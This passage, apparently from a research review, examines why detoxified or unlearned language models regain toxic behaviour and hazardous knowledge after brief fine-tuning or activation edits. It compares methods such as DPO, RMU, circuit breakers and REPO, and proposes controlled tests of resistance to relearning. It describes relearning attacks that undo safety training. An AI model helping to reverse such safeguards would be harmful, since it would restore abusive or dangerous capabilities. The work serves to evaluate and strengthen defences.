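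The small size of DPO's weight changes may also help explain why toxic behaviour is recoverable. Lee and colleagues report that parameters differed from the originals by less than 0.00001 on average, measured by their norm. At the attack's learning rate, even three updates could move a weight by about 0.00003. This comparison is rough because the two studies trained separate DPO models, and the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

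Synthetic tasks with known rules provide more direct evidence. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities and usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task that needed the hidden capability, the capability came back after a few gradient steps. The wrappers were in the late layers, whereas Lee and colleagues found DPO's changes throughout the network, so the two kinds of suppression have similar effects but occur in different places.

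An attack may not need to reverse all of the weight change made by unlearning. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tested models whose weights lie on the straight line between an original model and one that has unlearned particular texts. Along much of this line, the models behaved almost like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only near certain points. With increasing distance from the original, the ability to reproduce the texts word for word disappeared before the underlying knowledge did. If toxicity behaves similarly, moving the weights part of the way back could restore most of it, although fine-tuning need not follow this line.

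Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested the offset idea on toxicity without changing any weights. For each layer, they calculated the average difference between the original and detoxified models' hidden states on toxic text, then removed that direction while the detoxified model generated text. On GPT-2 Medium, this raised the RealToxicity score from 0.224 to 0.315 for DPO and from 0.230 to 0.335 for NPO, restoring about a third of the toxicity each method had removed. On Gemma-2B it had almost no effect, with the DPO model's score rising from 0.244 to 0.248.

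A single direction per layer therefore accounts for some of the suppression in GPT-2 but hardly any in Gemma-2B. The Gemma result does not show that the model has lost the ability to produce toxic text, because its hidden states may have changed in a more complicated way. For unlearned facts, by contrast, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) used a similar correction to the hidden states to recover knowledge from both Gemma and Qwen models, and the correction worked better on Gemma.

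### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

Lee and colleagues' account suggested that DPO works mainly by quietening a few toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, was one of the researchers.

They took each original model and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations, changing nothing else. If these neurons were the main cause of the fall in toxicity, this should have reproduced most of it. The scores below come from Detoxify, so they are not comparable with Perspective scores.

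| Model | Original | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons in the original explanation account for 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, the one model that Lee and colleagues had studied, compared with 16.5 per cent in Mistral and about 3 per cent in Llama and Gemma.

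Most of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from small shifts in activation across the whole network. After DPO, between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons pushed the hidden state less towards toxicity than before, and the rest pushed it more. These opposing changes largely cancel out, leaving a net fall in toxicity.

The last column of the table covers only the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity. Yushi Yang and colleagues sorted these neurons into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was originally positive or slightly negative. Neurons that point towards toxicity became less active, and those that point away from it became more active. Copying the shifts of all four groups into the original models reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. Some of this reduction may reflect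 poorer writing, because the F1 score also fell in every model, for example from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2.

The shifts can be very small. In another experiment, the researchers changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, in the direction that reduces toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, though again with some loss in F1.

The correction changes the explanation of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but the toxic vectors still survive DPO. In all four models, the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. Yushi Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. They did not test this by fine-tuning. If they are right, an attacker would not need to find the toxic neurons, because ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the whole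 network.

### Toxicity across the layers

Lee and colleagues measured toxicity along one direction, taken from the last layer. Atil and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of several layers in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the directions changed considerably with depth. Most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Similarity was lowest in the early layers and higher near the output. In the layer 11 probe, many dimensions contributed and no small group dominated.

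A similarity of, say, 0.4 indicates a strong relationship in a model like this, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space almost always have a similarity very close to zero. The layers seem to represent toxicity in related ways, but not similarly enough for removing one direction to remove it from every layer.

This may be why a method designed to remove hazardous knowledge works poorly on toxicity. When Atil and colleagues reused their RMU-style objective, toxicity fell by only 2 to 3 per cent. A new objective that targeted a separate toxic direction at each of nine layers reduced it by 6 to 24 per cent across Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Olmo models. In Llama, changing only one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, while changing three or more usually reduced it more, especially if they included middle and late layers.

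RMU reduced toxicity more in the main relearning study, where it lowered the RealToxicity scores of GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B by more than a quarter. Different models and classifiers may explain the gap. Incoherent text may also explain it, since RMU produced such text in GPT-2 Small and it tends to get a low toxicity score.

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, found that the location also depends on the model. In a small Qwen model, activations on toxic and neutral prompts differed most in the early feed-forward layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a related test based on gradients pointed to late layers, in both attention and feed-forward parts. Editing the feed-forward parts made Llama's output less toxic according to one classifier, but editing attention alone made it more toxic. These methods identify where a model reacts differently to toxic text, which may not be where it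 produces such text.

Toxicity that is spread across layers should be harder to remove completely. If unlearning suppresses it at one layer, the other layers may keep enough of it for fine-tuning to restore the behaviour. This prediction is reasonable, but neither Atil and colleagues nor Beniwal and Singh tested it with a relearning attack.

### Suppressing neurons in models that unlearned facts

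Experiments on unlearned facts show a similar separation between what a model stores and how it uses it. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn well-known subjects such as Harry Potter. They then put parts of the original model back, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the output returned to normal:

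recovery = 1 − *d*(restored) / *d*(unlearned),

where *d* is the average squared difference from the original model's output scores. A value of 1 means full recovery.

Restoring the original value vectors had almost no effect, with recovery below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the neurons' activations in just the last two or three layers raised recovery to at least 0.8, and restoring attention as well raised the peak above 0.9. Unlearning had therefore mainly changed which stored information the models used. The high recovery figures need some caution because activations copied from the original model contain some of its knowledge. The value vector result is more informative because it shows that changes to those vectors did not cause the forgetting.

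Unlearning can also recruit neurons to work against the old ones. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation *h* by the rate at which the answer's probability *P* changes with that activation:

*A* = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*.

A positive influence means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means that it suppresses it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. For most methods, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell. The researchers call the new suppressors "spurious unlearning neurons".

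An unlearned model can favour the correct answer less often than chance, which is possible only if it still has information about which answer is correct. Nakyeong Yang and colleagues checked how often the middle layers of an unlearned Llama model favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one. A model with no information about the answer would do this half the time. After one common unlearning method, some layers did it only about 20 per cent of the time.

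They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested it on others that it had been getting wrong. Accuracy rose from zero to 68 per cent after unlearning with gradient ascent, 53 per cent with RMU, 32 per cent with DPO and 18 per cent with NPO. The questions had three options, so guessing would get about 33 per cent, and only the first two results are clear evidence of recovered knowledge. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary, harmless instructions raised none of the Llama models above the guessing level, but it did restore facts in a Qwen-2.5 model that had unlearned through gradient ascent, whose accuracy rose from zero to 64 per cent.

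The suppressors seem to be at least partly responsible for the recovery. When the researchers added a penalty against new negative influence to one unlearning method, accuracy after the same attack was 15 per cent instead of 48. Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis for toxicity, but Yushi Yang and colleagues found a close parallel. DPO made neurons that oppose toxicity more active, and fine-tuning could weaken that opposition without rebuilding the toxic neurons. REPO is meant to avoid this problem, and it changes the neurons most aligned with toxicity more than DPO or NPO does.

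### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define recoverability by comparing three versions of a model. Let *E* measure its performance on whatever it was supposed to forget, with *M*₀ the original model, *M*ᵤ the unlearned one and *M*ᵣ the same model after brief fine-tuning. Forgetting is reversible if

*E*(*M*ᵤ) ≪ *E*(*M*ᵣ) ≈ *E*(*M*₀),

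and irreversible if

*E*(*M*ᵤ) ≈ *E*(*M*ᵣ) ≪ *E*(*M*₀).

Successful unlearning should be irreversible on the forget set and leave everything else intact. Otherwise a developer could achieve it by destroying the model.

That is roughly what happened in their experiments. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, for 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model predicted 78.9 per cent of tokens correctly on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. The table shows these accuracies after unlearning and after relearning.

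| Learning rate in unlearning | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed badly damaged but recovered almost completely. At the highest rate it did not recover, but it had also lost its ability to predict the text it was supposed to keep. Some of the recovery on the forget set may be new learning, since accuracy ended slightly above its original level.

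Xu and colleagues found that hidden states separated reversible from irreversible forgetting more clearly than accuracy, which could not reliably distinguish them on its own before relearning. When forgetting was reversible, the hidden states kept much of their original structure, and fine-tuning restored the rest about equally well whether it used forget data, retain data or unrelated text. When forgetting was irreversible, the hidden states had changed heavily across many layers, and fine-tuning did not restore them.

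One explanation for why toxic behaviour stays recoverable uses a simplified network in which unlearning adds a change *E*ᵢ to the weights *W*ᵢ of each layer. The effect on the output is a sum of terms, some involving a change to one layer and others involving changes to two or more. If the changes are small and affect few layers, the single-layer terms dominate and are easy to reverse. Large changes across many layers compound one another, making them harder to reverse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also changes many layers, but its changes are so small that, by this argument, forgetting should still be reversible.

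The toxicity results do not fit clearly into either category. On RealToxicity, the attack with ten toxic texts reversed a little under half of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 Medium's toxicity. Ten texts may have been too few to reverse the rest. The definitions also do not cover a model that becomes more toxic than the original, as GPT-2 Medium did with circuit breakers.

A much smaller experiment shows how suppression can turn into real weakening. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, and trained it to stop reporting one feature. When they kept the compression stage fixed, the network stopped reporting the feature but still contained it. Restoring one number from the original network raised detection from 0.505 to 0.815, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

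The same repair no longer worked when the compression stage could also change. Training the network only on the other 15 features weakened the hidden one, because the hidden feature took up shared space and interfered with their reconstruction. A linear probe could then barely detect it. A more flexible classifier still scored 0.72, but adding a little noise reduced its score to chance. Large language models may behave differently, but the experiment is a reason for caution when a linear probe finds no toxicity in a detoxified model.

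## Scoring resistance separately from forgetting

A model that scores low on toxicity after unlearning can still score high after a relearning attack. Circuit breakers gave GPT-2 Medium one of the lowest scores on PairToxicity before fine-tuning on toxic texts and by far the highest score afterwards. Evaluations therefore need to measure resistance to relearning separately, with controls that distinguish the return of old toxicity from new learning.

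### Rankings before and after the attack

REPO reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score on PairToxicity from 0.281 to 0.116, and circuit breakers reduced it to 0.120. After fine-tuning on ten toxic texts, the REPO model scored 0.169 and the circuit breakers model 0.438. A developer who looked only at the scores before fine-tuning would have had no reason to prefer either method.

The table ranks the methods from least toxic (1) to most toxic (5) before and after this attack, using the scores that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report.

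| Model and test set | REPO | NPO | DPO | RMU | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, PairToxicity | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 2 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 5 |
| GPT-2 Medium, RealToxicity | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 5 |
| Gemma-2B, PairToxicity | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 5 | 3 → 2 |
| Gemma-2B, RealToxicity | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 5 | 4 → 3 |

Toxicity before the attack gives some indication of toxicity after it, since REPO ranked first on every test both before and after. But it didn't help identify the worst failures, because the method that ranked last after the attack had never ranked last before it.

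Circuit breakers had the opposite result on Gemma-2B. They reduced the PairToxicity score only from 0.208 to 0.160, and the attack left it almost unchanged at 0.161. Even after the attack, the REPO model was much less toxic, at 0.108.

### The recovered fraction

One way to score robustness is to divide the toxicity that came back by the toxicity that unlearning had removed:

recovered fraction = (*T*(*M*ᵣ) − *T*(*M*ᵤ)) / (*T*(*M*₀) − *T*(*M*ᵤ)),

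where *T* is the toxicity score, *M*₀ the original model, *M*ᵤ the unlearned model and *M*ᵣ the same model after the attack. A value of 0 means that no toxicity returned, and 100 per cent means that the model is as toxic as it was originally. For DPO on GPT-2 Medium and RealToxicity, the calculation is (0.357 − 0.224) / (0.513 − 0.224) = 0.133 / 0.289, or 46 per cent.

The table gives the results for all five methods on that model and test set.

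| Method | Removed by unlearning | Rise after the attack | Recovered fraction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.307 | 0.088 | 29% | 0.294 |
| DPO | 0.289 | 0.133 | 46% | 0.357 |
| NPO | 0.283 | 0.147 | 52% | 0.377 |
| RMU | 0.150 | 0.100 | 67% | 0.463 |
| CB | 0.181 | 0.346 | 191% | 0.678 |

The methods rank in the same order on PairToxicity, with recovered fractions of 32, 41, 43, 58 and 198 per cent. "Recovered fraction" is a little misleading for circuit breakers, because a model cannot recover more toxicity than it lost.

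The fractions also depend on the original score, which is uncertain for GPT-2 Medium. If we used Lee and colleagues' measurement of 0.453 instead of 0.513, DPO's fraction would be 58 per cent and REPO's 36 per cent, but the order of the methods would not change.

The recovered fraction is misleading when unlearning removed little or no toxicity. On PairToxicity, NPO left Gemma-2B at 0.247, above the original 0.208, so the denominator is negative. The attack then raised the score by 0.008, which gives a fraction of −21 per cent, as if the attack had made the model less toxic. RMU left the score at 0.206, so the denominator is only 0.002 and the fraction is 6,150 per cent. If the RMU model had scored 0.196 before the attack, a difference that could easily arise by chance, the fraction would have been about 1,100 per cent.

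Small errors matter even when the denominator is a reasonable size, because an error in the post-attack score changes the fraction by that error divided by the amount removed. Scores for the same method seem to vary by about 0.02 between runs. An error of that size changes the fraction by 7 percentage points for DPO and 13 for RMU in the table, but by 42 for circuit breakers on Gemma-2B and PairToxicity.

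### Fraction, final score or raw rise

The final score matters most to someone deciding whether to release a model, because it measures how toxic the model is after the attack. It is less useful for explaining differences between methods, since one can score lower either because its unlearning lasts or because it removed more toxicity in the first place.

The raw rise in toxicity has the opposite weakness, since it favours methods that removed little toxicity in the first place. On GPT-2 Medium and PairToxicity, RMU had the smallest rise, 0.038, compared with 0.053 for REPO, but the RMU model was more toxic before the attack than the REPO model was after it.

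*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* has a similar case with hazardous knowledge about computer security. One method let accuracy rise by 11.6 percentage points, from 31.7 to 43.3 per cent, and another by 17.0, from 20.2 to 37.2. The first method had the smaller rise but left the attacker with more knowledge. Random guessing gets about 25 per cent on these questions, so nearly 5 points of the larger rise only brought the model back to chance.

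The recovered fraction corrects for the amount removed, but it can still make weak unlearning look strong. On Gemma-2B and PairToxicity, the fraction is 2 per cent for circuit breakers and 20 per cent for REPO, although the REPO model still had a much better score after the attack. Researchers should therefore publish the original, pre-attack and post-attack scores together, and treat the fraction as a summary of them.

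### The same attack on a retrained model

None of these measures can separate recovery from new learning. The usual control is to apply the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the forget set. Whatever that model gains must be new learning, so an unlearned model that gains much more has probably retained some of what it was meant to forget.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this control on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. They trained their main network on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, then used a range of methods, including circuit breakers, to make it unlearn 500 aeroplane pictures, a tenth of that class.

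The test used the most unusual aeroplane pictures, which a network rarely recognises unless it has trained on them. Typical pictures would have shown nothing, because a network classifies nearly all of them correctly even if it has never seen them.

The retrained network got slightly under half of the unusual aeroplanes right because it had learned from the other 4,500. The goal of unlearning was therefore an accuracy of about 50 per cent, not zero, and several methods came close. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks for ten epochs on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. For circuit breakers and some other methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent, while the retrained network stayed just below 50 per cent.

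This is strong evidence of recovery. The attack used the same retain pictures on both kinds of network, so those pictures alone cannot explain the jump. The unlearned networks' weights must have kept some information about the forgotten aeroplanes.

The researchers also added 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures to the attack and tested the networks on the rest. The retrained network improved slightly, which shows how much an attacker could teach it from scratch. In another version of the test, the forget set contained 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes. The retrained network did not improve with the extra examples, presumably because one odd picture of a cat reveals little about an odd picture of a lorry. Many of the unlearned networks again reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy. The main results held for a larger network and other collections of pictures, though networks generally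 resisted better when the unlearning method had moved their weights further.

The retain-only attack worked less well with photographs that the networks had never trained on. This may help explain why fine-tuning on nontoxic text restored almost no toxicity. The nontoxic continuations were the retain set for unlearning, but they were not in GPT-2's original training data, whereas the image classifiers had originally trained on their retain pictures. Fine-tuning the detoxified GPT-2 on harmless documents from its own pretraining would be closer to the image attack.

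A retrained model can also appear to recover something it never learned. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested classifiers that had unlearned an entire class of pictures. Their attack uses no pictures and retrains only the final layer. It generates random vectors in place of hidden states and has the final layer classify them. It then relabels the vectors the layer classified with the least certainty as the forgotten class, and trains the layer on these and on the vectors it classified with the most certainty, which keep their labels.

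On CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy on the forgotten class from 1 to 96 per cent for a method called Bad Teacher, and from 0 to 33 per cent for both a method called SCRUB and the retrained network used as a control. The average therefore gives no sign that SCRUB left any of the class behind, although without the control it would seem to have left a third. The retrained network improved because features it had learned from the other nine classes also helped with the tenth.

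Dehghani and colleagues build this correction into their score. They first combine the gain on the forgotten class, *R*_f, with the share of other performance that survives the attack, *R*_r, defined as 1 minus any drop in accuracy on the remaining classes:

RS = 2*R*_f*R*_r / (*R*_f + *R*_r).

The score is low if either part is low, so an attack that makes a network label every picture as the forgotten class scores low. The retrained network's score for the same class is then subtracted. A similar correction for toxicity would subtract the control model's rise in toxicity from the detoxified model's.

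The toxicity study has neither this control nor one on the original models, so its results do not show how much of each rise was old behaviour returning.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, account for new learning by choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning have no mutual information with it. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights of a model that had truly lost this fact should not differ in any predictable way.

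One experiment made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on some of them and tested it on the others. The attack used 628 questions and the test used 157. The facts included the dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge. Because the attack questions did not contain or imply the test answers, a correct answer after the attack had to come from a lucky guess or from the model's weights.

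They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same attack.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method tested, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged other knowledge. This figure somewhat overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 65 per cent after the attack, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean that the unlearned model scored 57 per cent. On questions with four options, where guessing scores 25 per cent, the unlearned model would have about 80 per cent of the original model's lead over guessing. That still leaves little doubt that most of the knowledge had survived.

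The denominator is useful for toxicity too, because it includes the effect of the fine-tuning on a model that has unlearned nothing. If, for example, fine-tuning on ten toxic texts raised the original GPT-2 Medium's RealToxicity score from 0.513 to 0.60, using 0.60 as the original score in the recovered fraction would lower DPO's result from 46 to 35 per cent, and that of circuit breakers from 191 to 129 per cent. A value above 100 per cent would then mean that the detoxified model had become more toxic than the original under the same attack.

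The split between attack and test sets is harder to apply to toxic behaviour. Deeb and Roger checked their split with random birthdays for invented people. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays was trained on the attack set and then scored at most 31.2 per cent on the test set, not far above guessing. Toxic texts would fail this check, since each is an example of the same behaviour and training on some would make a model more likely to produce others. Deeb and Roger say that their method does not cover capabilities such as coding for much the same reason.

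Researchers could partly solve this by testing for a different kind of abuse from the one used in the attack. They could make the model unlearn every kind, fine-tune it on profanity and then test it for threats that contain no swear words. If threats returned, the model could not simply have copied them from the attack texts. It might still have learned a general hostility from the profanity, so the experiment would need the original model as a control.

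Another option is to make part of the behaviour arbitrary. A model could learn a made-up insult for each of several hundred invented peoples, unlearn them all, and then train on half of them. If the other insults came back, they must have survived unlearning, because they could not be inferred from the half used in training. This would test the memory of particular insults more than the tendency to use them. It might also overstate how well unlearning works. Deeb and Roger taught their model the random birthdays by fine-tuning, and two of their three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent on them.

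### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Researchers can also compare models that had forgotten similar amounts before the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* does this to test an addition to an existing method. The addition steers unlearning towards the directions in which hidden states vary least. The researchers saved a copy of the model after every epoch of unlearning, with and without the addition, and attacked each copy separately. They then compared copies that had almost the same accuracy on the forgotten questions and a similar loss on Wikipedia text.

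The table shows accuracy on hazardous questions before and after the attack, first for the models in the main comparison and then for the matched copies.

| Subject and comparison | Existing method | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security, main | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Computer security, matched | 23.6% → 38.9% | 23.9% → 32.6% |
| Biology, main | 22.1% → 29.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
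| Biology, matched | 23.2% → 29.6% | 22.8% → 25.4% |

The addition helped in every comparison. For computer security, though, the difference between the two rises shrank from 11.3 to 6.6 points once the starting accuracies matched, so a good part of the original difference came from the models' different starting accuracies. Matching changed little for biology, where the starting accuracies were already close.

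Models matched on forgetting can still differ in how much training they received. The matched security model with the addition had gone through 208 unlearning steps, compared with 96 for the existing method. The extra steps may be justified by the better resistance, but they could also account for some of it.

In some of the toxicity results for GPT-2 Medium, the methods happen to have nearly the same starting score, as REPO, DPO and NPO do on RealToxicity. The starting scores of REPO and circuit breakers on PairToxicity are even closer, differing by only 0.004.

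Researchers could match the other methods deliberately by saving copies of the model throughout detoxification. For example, they could stop DPO when GPT-2 Medium reaches 0.363 on RealToxicity, the same score it had after RMU, and then attack both models. They would also have to match how well the models write, because a fluent model and one that produces gibberish can have the same toxicity score. Some methods may be unable to reach a low enough score without severely damaging the model, in which case researchers would have to compare the methods at a weaker level of detoxification.

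### Why toxicity has no obvious retrained model

For the 500 aeroplanes, a retrained model is easy to define: leave out those pictures and train again. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this task untraining. It removes the effect of particular examples. They reserve the word unlearning for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the examples only illustrate. (Triantafillou also worked on REPO and on the aeroplane experiments.)

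If *D* is the training data and *S* the forget set, the two tasks have different ideal models:

- Untraining should match a model trained on *D* without *S*.
- Unlearning should match a model trained on *D* without *S*_full, which is every example of the behaviour in *D*.

The two are the same if the forget set contains every example, as when a classifier unlearns an entire class of pictures. They differ for toxic language, which Triantafillou and colleagues list among the broader uses of unlearning.

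The untraining ideal makes no sense for PairToxicity. GPT-2 never trained on the toxic continuations, so the perfectly untrained model would be the original GPT-2, with its toxicity unchanged.

The unlearning ideal is closer to what a developer wants, but it would require finding every toxic document in the training data, and the forget set does not determine which documents count as toxic. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a sample of examples does not uniquely identify a behaviour. PairToxicity could represent toxicity in general or mainly profanity, and each interpretation implies a different retrained model.

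Some abilities may have no natural set of examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues mention detecting edges in pictures, which a network could learn from almost any photograph, and exclude such cases from their definition. Toxicity seems to fall between these cases and abilities with a clear set of examples. Abusive forum posts are fairly easy to identify, but a model could also put together a cruel remark using words learned from novels, court reports and the news.

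A model trained on carefully filtered text might therefore still write some abuse, and ten toxic examples might teach it to write much more. A detoxified model that relearned toxicity equally fast would then meet the standard, even though its toxicity score rose sharply. Without a retrained model, nobody knows how large a rise to expect.

Researchers could build an approximate reference for a model as small as GPT-2. They would train two models from scratch on the open recreation of GPT-2's training data, one on all of the text and one without documents that score above a chosen toxicity cutoff. They would then detoxify the first model and use the second as the retrained model. Training both themselves would ensure that the models differed only in the filtering. The cutoff would remain debatable, but training a third model with a stricter one would show how much the choice matters.

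### A sound test for toxicity

A test along these lines would have six steps:

1. Train the full and filtered models, then detoxify copies of the full model with each method, saving them at regular intervals.
2. Select copies with nearly equal toxicity scores on unfamiliar prompts and similar performance on neutral text. Read a sample of their outputs to rule out gibberish.
3. Give the same fine-tuning to the selected copies, the full model and the filtered model, with the same texts in the same order. Repeat it with several random samples of texts and several attack strengths.
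4. Keep at least one kind of abuse out of the attack texts and score it separately.
5. Publish every model's scores before and after the attack, with the spread between runs, and save the generated texts so that others can score them again.
6. Calculate the recovered fraction only where unlearning lowered the toxicity score by at least 0.1. Below that, an error of 0.02 in the post-attack score would move the result by more than 20 percentage points.

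## Erasing the internal features of toxicity

REPO trains a language model so that its hidden states on toxic text resemble those on nontoxic text. A small classifier learns to tell the two apart, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the classifier fail. But one classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information distinguishing toxic from nontoxic text is gone, and a simple test on GPT-2 Medium suggests that some of it remained.

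### How the training works

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues attach the classifier, a small neural network with 16 hidden units, to the model's last layer. For GPT-2 Small, the classifier has about 12,000 parameters, compared with the model's 124 million. It receives the hidden state of one token at a time and estimates the probability *q* that the token belongs to a toxic sequence.

Each prompt in PairToxicity gives one nontoxic and one toxic sequence. Let *d* be 0 for a nontoxic sequence *s* and 1 for a toxic one, and let |*s*| be its number of tokens. The erasure loss, averaged over all sequences, is

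*L*_erase = −(1/|*s*|) Σₜ [*d* log *q*ₜ + (1 − *d*) log(1 − *q*ₜ)].

A toxic token that the classifier rates at 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11. A classifier that can only guess rates every token at 0.5, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per token. Training adjusts the classifier to lower this loss and the language model to raise it.

The model could raise the loss by giving every token the same hidden state, but it would then be useless. A retain loss therefore keeps its predictions on nontoxic sequences close to those of a frozen copy of the original:

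*L*_retain = (1/|*s*|) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ⁰(*v*) log(*p*ₜ⁰(*v*) / *p*ₜ(*v*)),

where *p*ₜ⁰(*v*) and *p*ₜ(*v*) are the probabilities that the original and the current model give to token *v* as the next one. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two models agree on every possible next token.

The language model then minimises

α *L*_retain − (1 − α) *L*_erase,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between preserving and erasing.

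Training must lower the classifier's loss when updating the classifier and raise the same loss when updating the model. A gradient reversal layer between them does both in a single calculation. It passes the hidden states to the classifier unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back to the model, so the model's updates hurt the classifier instead of helping it.

One training step works as follows:

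1. Take a batch of prompts and join each one to its nontoxic and its toxic continuation.
2. Run the nontoxic sequences through the current model and the frozen original, and calculate *L*_retain.
3. Run both kinds of sequence through the current model, apply the classifier to every token's hidden state, and calculate *L*_erase.
4. Update the classifier's weights to lower *L*_erase.
5. Update the model's weights by gradient descent on α *L*_retain + (1 − α) *L*_erase. The plus sign is correct here because the reversal layer has already flipped the gradient of *L*_erase.

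The experiments used α = 0.2 for both GPT-2 models and 0.5 for Gemma-2B. According to the formula, GPT-2's training gave erasure four times as much weight as preservation. But the paper's appendix describes α as the weight on the classifier's loss, which would reverse the ratio. Anyone repeating the GPT-2 experiments would have to check the code to find out whether the formula or the appendix is right.

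### An earlier version for images

Gradient reversal comes from domain adaptation, which aims to make a network trained on one kind of data work on another. *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) used it to make image classifiers forget particular pictures. The method, SURE, has the same lead researcher as REPO. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the forget set from similar pictures that the network was not trained on, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. Ordinary training on the retain set preserves the network's accuracy.

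SURE aims to make a forgotten picture look to the network like any other unseen picture, as it would if the network had been retrained without it. REPO compares toxic text with nontoxic text, so it tries to remove a difference in content. A GPT-2 retrained without toxic documents would probably still represent an insult differently from a compliment, so REPO attempts to remove more than retraining would.

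### Why matching hidden states should prevent abuse

The case for REPO rests on how a language model chooses its next token. The last hidden state *h* determines a score for every token in the vocabulary,

*z* = *Wh* + *b*,

where *W* and *b* are fixed once training ends, and the scores determine the probabilities. If *h* is the same after an insult as after a harmless phrase, the model must predict the same next words in both cases. It could no longer continue the abuse any more readily than it would continue the harmless text.

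Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues call this argument an informal rationale, and REPO only approximates the match that the argument requires. The argument concerns two continuations of the same prompt, but the classifier receives one token's state with no information about which prompt it belongs to. The two sets of states could therefore have the same overall distribution across thousands of prompts and still differ from each other on every prompt.

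Even the overall match between the two distributions depends on the classifier. For an ideal classifier and equal amounts of toxic and nontoxic text, the lowest possible erasure loss is ln 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. The loss would reach ln 2 only if the distributions were identical. But a classifier with 16 hidden units can be reduced to guessing while differences it cannot detect remain.

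The argument also explains only how REPO could stop a model from continuing abuse, not from starting it. At the last token of the prompt, the toxic and nontoxic sequences are still identical, so there is nothing to match. The retain loss also trains the model to keep its original predictions there, including the probability it gives to a swear word. Training may well have wider effects than this argument predicts. But many RealToxicity prompts are already abusive, so a method that mainly stopped abuse from continuing could still do well on them.

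### Fresh classifiers can recover erased information

Researchers had used similar training to keep a writer's race, gender or age out of a network's hidden states. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks to judge a tweet's sentiment or predict whether it mentioned another user. They also used gradient reversal to train the networks to hide the writer's race, with race labels based largely on dialect.

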